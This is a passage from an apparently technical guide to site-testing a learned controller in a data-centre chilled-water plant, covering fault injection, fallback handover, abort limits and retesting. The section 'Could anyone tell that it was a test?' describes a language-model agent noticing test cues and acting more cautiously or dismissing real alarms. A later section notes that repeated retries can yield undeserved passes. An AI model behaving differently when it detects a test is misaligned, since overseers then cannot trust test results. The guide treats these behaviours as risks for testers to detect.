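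Testers can inject false signals at this stage by subtracting 2 °C from the copy of the readings that goes to the learned controller. This carries almost no risk, but only the first proposal after the fault is very informative, as with Yokogawa's checks against past data. Nobody carries out that proposal, so the falsified reading stays at 9 °C, whereas in a real run the water would warm until the reading returned to 11 °C.

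Ali and colleagues similarly argue that shadow running and a 60-day replay of recorded data can show that a controller is fit to take over, but only a trial in which it moves the valves can show that it performs better than the existing one.

### Testing the fallback before the controller

The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), the guide for the start-up tests described earlier, recommends ordering tests so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. The first on-site tests in the chilled-water plant therefore leave out the learned controller.

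Engineers start by switching control to the fallback while everything is healthy. With the fallback running, they then trip both running chillers and time the recovery. They also check the alarms, the chillers' low-flow switches and the servers' high-temperature shutdown. For some of these tests, a technician can disconnect a sensor and feed its input from a signal generator. West Virginia University's *Commissioning of HVAC* (2006), a specification for building contractors, generally recommends this method for testing and calibrating such inputs.

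The fallback also has to work when the water is already warm. In August 2023, a lightning strike caused a voltage dip that shut down chillers at a Microsoft data centre site in Sydney, and 13 of them didn't restart automatically. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reports that a preliminary investigation found the pumps hadn't received a run signal from the chillers. Technicians went from roof to roof restarting the chillers by hand. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*, the loop water was so warm by the time they reached the last five that the chillers' protection blocked the restart.

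A fallback that works at 11 °C can therefore fail at 16 °C. The engineers should repeat the restart with warmer water, preferably at a low heat load, which leaves more time if a chiller fails to start. The consultant John Booth, quoted in Data Center Dynamics, wants test programmes to include chiller failure and the recovery procedures.

### The abort limit

With all cooling lost, the water warms at a rate of

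heat load ÷ (mass of water × heat capacity) = 1,000 kW ÷ (50,000 kg × 4.19 kJ per kg per °C),

which is 0.0048 °C a second, or 0.29 °C a minute. The water reaches its limit in 21 minutes. Since the fallback needs eight of those, handover must come by minute 13, when the water is at 14.7 °C. That temperature is the abort limit. A real plan would set it a little lower to allow for sensor error and slow reactions, and every 0.3 °C of margin costs the learned controller about a minute.

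The chillers can trip at any point in the five-minute cycle, so the controller gets two or three decisions before the handover. In the run below, it gets three but never starts the standby chillers.

| Minute | Water | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 °C | Both running chillers trip |
| 2 | 11.6 °C | First decision |
| 7 | 13.0 °C | Second decision |
| 12 | 14.4 °C | Third decision |
| 13 | 14.7 °C | Abort limit, and the fallback takes over |
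| 21 | 17.0 °C | Cooling matches the heat load again |

This run shows that the handover works, but not whether the controller would have recovered. Suppose the standby chillers also take eight minutes when the learned controller starts them. If it starts them at minute 2, cooling returns at minute 10 and the water peaks at 13.9 °C. If it waits until minute 7, cooling would return at minute 15 with the water at 15.3 °C, well within the limit, but the abort would already have ended the test. With this abort limit, the test can record a recovery only if the controller starts the chillers at its first decision.

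Worse, the handover could interrupt a recovery already under way. If the fallback restarts the start-up sequence at minute 13, cooling returns at minute 21 instead of minute 15. The testers should check on the bench what the fallback does with a chiller that is already starting.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* reports the same loss of evidence in a simulation of a robot arm with a learned controller. Over 10,000 scenarios, the protective layer sometimes stepped in although the controller would have finished safely. Researchers can let a simulated run continue to find this out, but testers on site can't see how a run would have ended. The institute reasonably accepts these unnecessary interventions for the sake of safety.

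At half load, the water takes 42 minutes to reach 17 °C, and the handover can wait until minute 34. The controller then gets six or seven decisions, and the test can record a recovery that starts as late as the fifth. The abort limit rises to 15.9 °C because the water warms less during the handover. But the plant is in a different operating state at half load, perhaps with one chiller running instead of two, and low load can cause other problems. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a learned controller let the chillers fall below their minimum load more often than the rule-based baseline did, though only briefly and when demand was very low. A recovery at half load is therefore limited evidence that the controller would recover on a hot afternoon.

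The 50 m³ of water in this example is also a generous assumption. A model of a cooling failure in ACHR News' *The Heat Is On but the CRACs Are Off* uses 10 gallons per ton of cooling capacity, or about 11 m³ per MW. With so little water in the plant, the water would warm by 6 °C in four and a half minutes, possibly before the learned controller had made a decision and certainly before this fallback could help. The owner of such a plant shouldn't trip all the chillers at full load. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, by the engineering firm Cundall, says that temperatures in high-density data centres rise within seconds.

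Restart times vary just as much. According to a Trane brochure, a chiller with the company's rapid-restart feature is back above 80% of capacity 160 seconds after a power cut, compared with 15 minutes without the feature. If the fallback in the example needed 15 minutes, the handover would have to happen by minute 6, after one or two decisions.

The calculation needs checking against the plant before anyone relies on it. *Characterization of Transient Air Temperatures in a Data Center Following Chiller Failure* combines a similar energy balance with measurements from two pump failures. Here, the earlier fallback test provides the measurement. During that test, the water should have warmed by about 2.3 °C in eight minutes. If it warmed by 2.8 °C, the handover has to happen by minute 9. The most likely cause of the extra warming is poor mixing. Water returns from the servers several degrees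 warmer than it left and passes through the stopped chillers uncooled, so if some of it bypasses the tank, the supply temperature rises much sooner than the average water temperature.

If the chillers' own restart limit locks them out at 16 °C, that figure replaces 17 °C in the calculation, and the handover again has to come by about minute 9.

### Running the tests

Before the first injection, the testers save a copy of the controller and switch off its learning. A system can have more than one component that learns. Ali and colleagues' system includes a forecasting network that learns every five minutes and a valve controller whose newer version learns every night. In the Trane buildings, Luo and colleagues retrained their model daily on all the data so far, and their controller occasionally chose an action to learn from it. The testers have to switch off this exploration as well, because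 an exploratory action during a fault test would be hard to interpret.

The plan designates the shift supervisor, at the control desk, to stop the test if needed, without having to give a reason. The lead tester and anyone in the plant room who sees a danger can also stop it. A separate thermometer triggers the handover automatically at the abort limit. Every stop has to remove the injected fault as well as switch controllers, because otherwise the fallback takes over with a sensor that still reads 2 °C low.

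The people who know the equipment should see the plan in advance. West Virginia University has its contractors review each procedure for feasibility, safety, and protection of the equipment and its warranty. Energy Code Ace's *12.7 Functional Performance Testing* lists prerequisites, risks to people and equipment, and the instruments testers need among the elements of a written procedure.

The tester injects false signals before physical faults because a keystroke can remove a false signal. NIST, the US standards institute, describes changing inputs and set points to force a system into the mode that a test requires. An article on commissioning in ACHR News recommends that each step specify which input to override and to what value, with pass criteria that everyone present can agree on. For the second fault in the list, the step might read: "At 10:00, subtract 2.0 °C from the supply temperature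 at the point where both controllers and the alarm receive it."

West Virginia University permits such overrides but advises avoiding them where possible, because other systems don't respond as they would to a real change. It prefers to change the conditions at the sensor, for example by warming an air sensor with a hair dryer. In the chilled-water plant, a technician could repeat the software test, and also test the wiring, by moving the sensor into a bath 2 °C colder than the supply water. The specification requires calibration first. Without it, an intended error of 2 °C might be 1 °C or 3 °C.

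If the false signals cause no trouble, the testers trip one chiller and later both. They record the readings the learned controller received, the true state of the plant, the actions the controller proposed, and the commands that reached the equipment.

The controller's proposals can differ from the commands that are carried out. In the Trane buildings, for example, the building's own control system could modify an action before passing it on. The records need a reading every few seconds, since a five-minute log would contain only four or five points in 21 minutes. Readings at the servers are useful too. *Chip to Chiller Experimental Cooling Failure Analysis* reports a deliberate cooling failure in a data centre with working servers, in which air flow, air temperatures and the servers' internal sensors were recorded along with the cooling data.

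After the tests, the testers restore everything they changed. The NRC recommends checklists and a log of temporary connections, and warns that temporary arrangements can invalidate a test by interfering with the system as built. The testers then load the saved controller and feed it a recorded day of readings. A fixed policy should make exactly the same proposals as it did before the tests. The controller resumes learning only after someone has removed the test period from the training data.

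### Reading the results

If both chillers trip and the water peaks at 13.9 °C, the result suggests that the learned controller handled the failure. Testers still need to confirm from the log that it started the standby chillers, because some chillers restart by themselves and an operator may have helped. Even if the controller did start them, this is a single success, which by the earlier zero-failure bound rules out only very high failure rates.

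A handover at the abort limit counts as a success for the fallback, but it leaves unknown whether the learned controller would have recovered. Suppose that in ten runs the controller recovers six times, reaches the abort limit three times, and once makes an obvious mistake by slowing the pumps. Its recovery rate in these runs is between 60% and 90%, depending on how the three interrupted runs would have ended. The testers should report the whole range. They can narrow it by continuing the three runs in a simulator, provided the simulator reproduces the warming they measured.

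It also matters what starts the handover. If the learned controller finds no safe action at minute 2 and hands back control itself, as the one in the Trane buildings could, it has at least responded to the problem while the water is still at 11.6 °C.

An unexpected protective trip means that the abort limit was reached too late or was set on the wrong quantity. For instance, one row of servers might overheat and shut down while the water is still at 14 °C. The plan was wrong even though the protection worked, and testing should stop until somebody knows why. Some trips are expected, such as when a chiller trips on low flow after a tester deliberately stops its pump.

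A pass for the wrong reason is the hardest outcome to spot. In the sensor test, an error of 2 °C should let the water settle at 13 °C, so almost any controller passes if the only requirement is to stay below 17 °C. A stricter criterion would require the reference thermometer to stay below 12.5 °C or an alarm to sound within 30 minutes. The chiller test can also become too easy if a cautious manager moves most of the computing elsewhere beforehand, because at 300 kW the water takes 70 minutes to reach its limit.

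The testers can catch both cases by first simulating each fault with a controller that never changes its settings. If that controller passes, they can't use the test to tell a good controller from a useless one.

Repeated attempts can also produce an undeserved pass. The *Sample Scope for Commissioning Services* from GSA, the US government's property agency, calls for retesting until performance is satisfactory. This makes sense for a miswired pump, which stays fixed once someone rewires it. But if a language-model agent fails twice and then passes without any change, it has passed one test in three, and the record should include all three results.

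### Could anyone tell that it was a test?

A fixed policy may respond to traces that a test leaves in the data, even though it has no information about audits. For example, a software offset appears in full at exactly 10:00, and a frozen signal lacks the usual noise. If the developers trained the controller on faults injected in the same way, it may handle these test faults better than a real drift. Testers can reduce this problem by copying the shape and noise of a drift from the plant's own records.

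A language-model agent can detect a test in more ways because it reads text. A sensor tag ending in "TEST" or a work order for Tuesday's audit could reveal it. The agent might then act more cautiously than usual, or dismiss a real alarm as part of the exercise. Testers can easily check for this in a simulator by running the same fault with and without the work order in the agent's input. If the decisions differ, the on-site result applies only when the agent's input reveals the test.

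The operators matter at least as much. Operators who know that a chiller will trip at ten o'clock have the manual open, and there may be extra staff in the room, so their response time is close to the best the plant can expect.

Unannounced tests would be more realistic but more dangerous, because an operator who believes the fault is real may shut down the hall or change a setting that makes the injected fault worse. If the operators are told only that the test will happen within a two-week window, they may mistake a real fault for the test. A plant that has ten real faults a year has about a one-in-three chance of at least one during the window.

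A partly blind test would be acceptable with some precautions. One person on every shift knows the schedule and can say immediately whether an alarm is part of the test. Only false signals are unannounced, and they end automatically after a set time. Chiller trips are announced because a technician could be working on the machine.

Another option is to announce every session but hide what it contains. The testers might run eight sessions and inject a fault in four of them, chosen at random. The operators will be more alert than in normal operation, but they can't prepare for a particular fault. The sessions without a fault also show how often the controller or the operators react to a fault that isn't there.

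### When to test again

| Change | What no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, or a new language model | Evidence about the controller's decisions | All faults in the simulator, then the handover and a few faults on site |
| New chiller, pump or sensor | Measured times and readings | The fallback tests and the faults that involve the new part |
| Heat load grows to 1.2 MW | The abort limit | The calculation and the timed fallback test |
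| New season | The operating state | The faults that matter in that season |

The third row is easy to overlook because no part of the cooling plant has changed. But at 1.2 MW the water reaches its limit in 17 minutes instead of 21, so the handover has to happen by minute 9. With the old abort limit of 14.7 °C, the water would reach 17.5 °C.

Nightly retraining is harder to handle, since nobody can run 365 on-site tests a year. Ali and colleagues plan a four-week trial of their controller, which retrains every night. One criterion is that the median difference between the new version's commands and those of a fixed earlier version is no more than 5 percentage points of valve opening. An owner could use the same limit to decide when to retest on site.

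Each new version has to be compared with the last one tested. If it were compared with the previous night's version, a drift of one point a night could add up to 30 points in a month without crossing the threshold. Each new version also needs to be run through the simulated faults, because a median mostly reflects ordinary hours, and two versions that agree almost perfectly in those hours can still do opposite things when a chiller trips.

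Some tests depend on the season. In winter, cold outside air may cool the water without the chillers. Tripping a chiller then tests nothing, and a stuck valve between the two cooling systems matters more. GSA asks for tests in both the heating and cooling seasons where possible, and West Virginia University postpones some tests until the weather is closer to the conditions the system was designed for. A full set of tests therefore takes about half a year. A controller that retrains monthly will change about six times in that period, so no single version will be tested in both seasons unless the owner stops retraining it.
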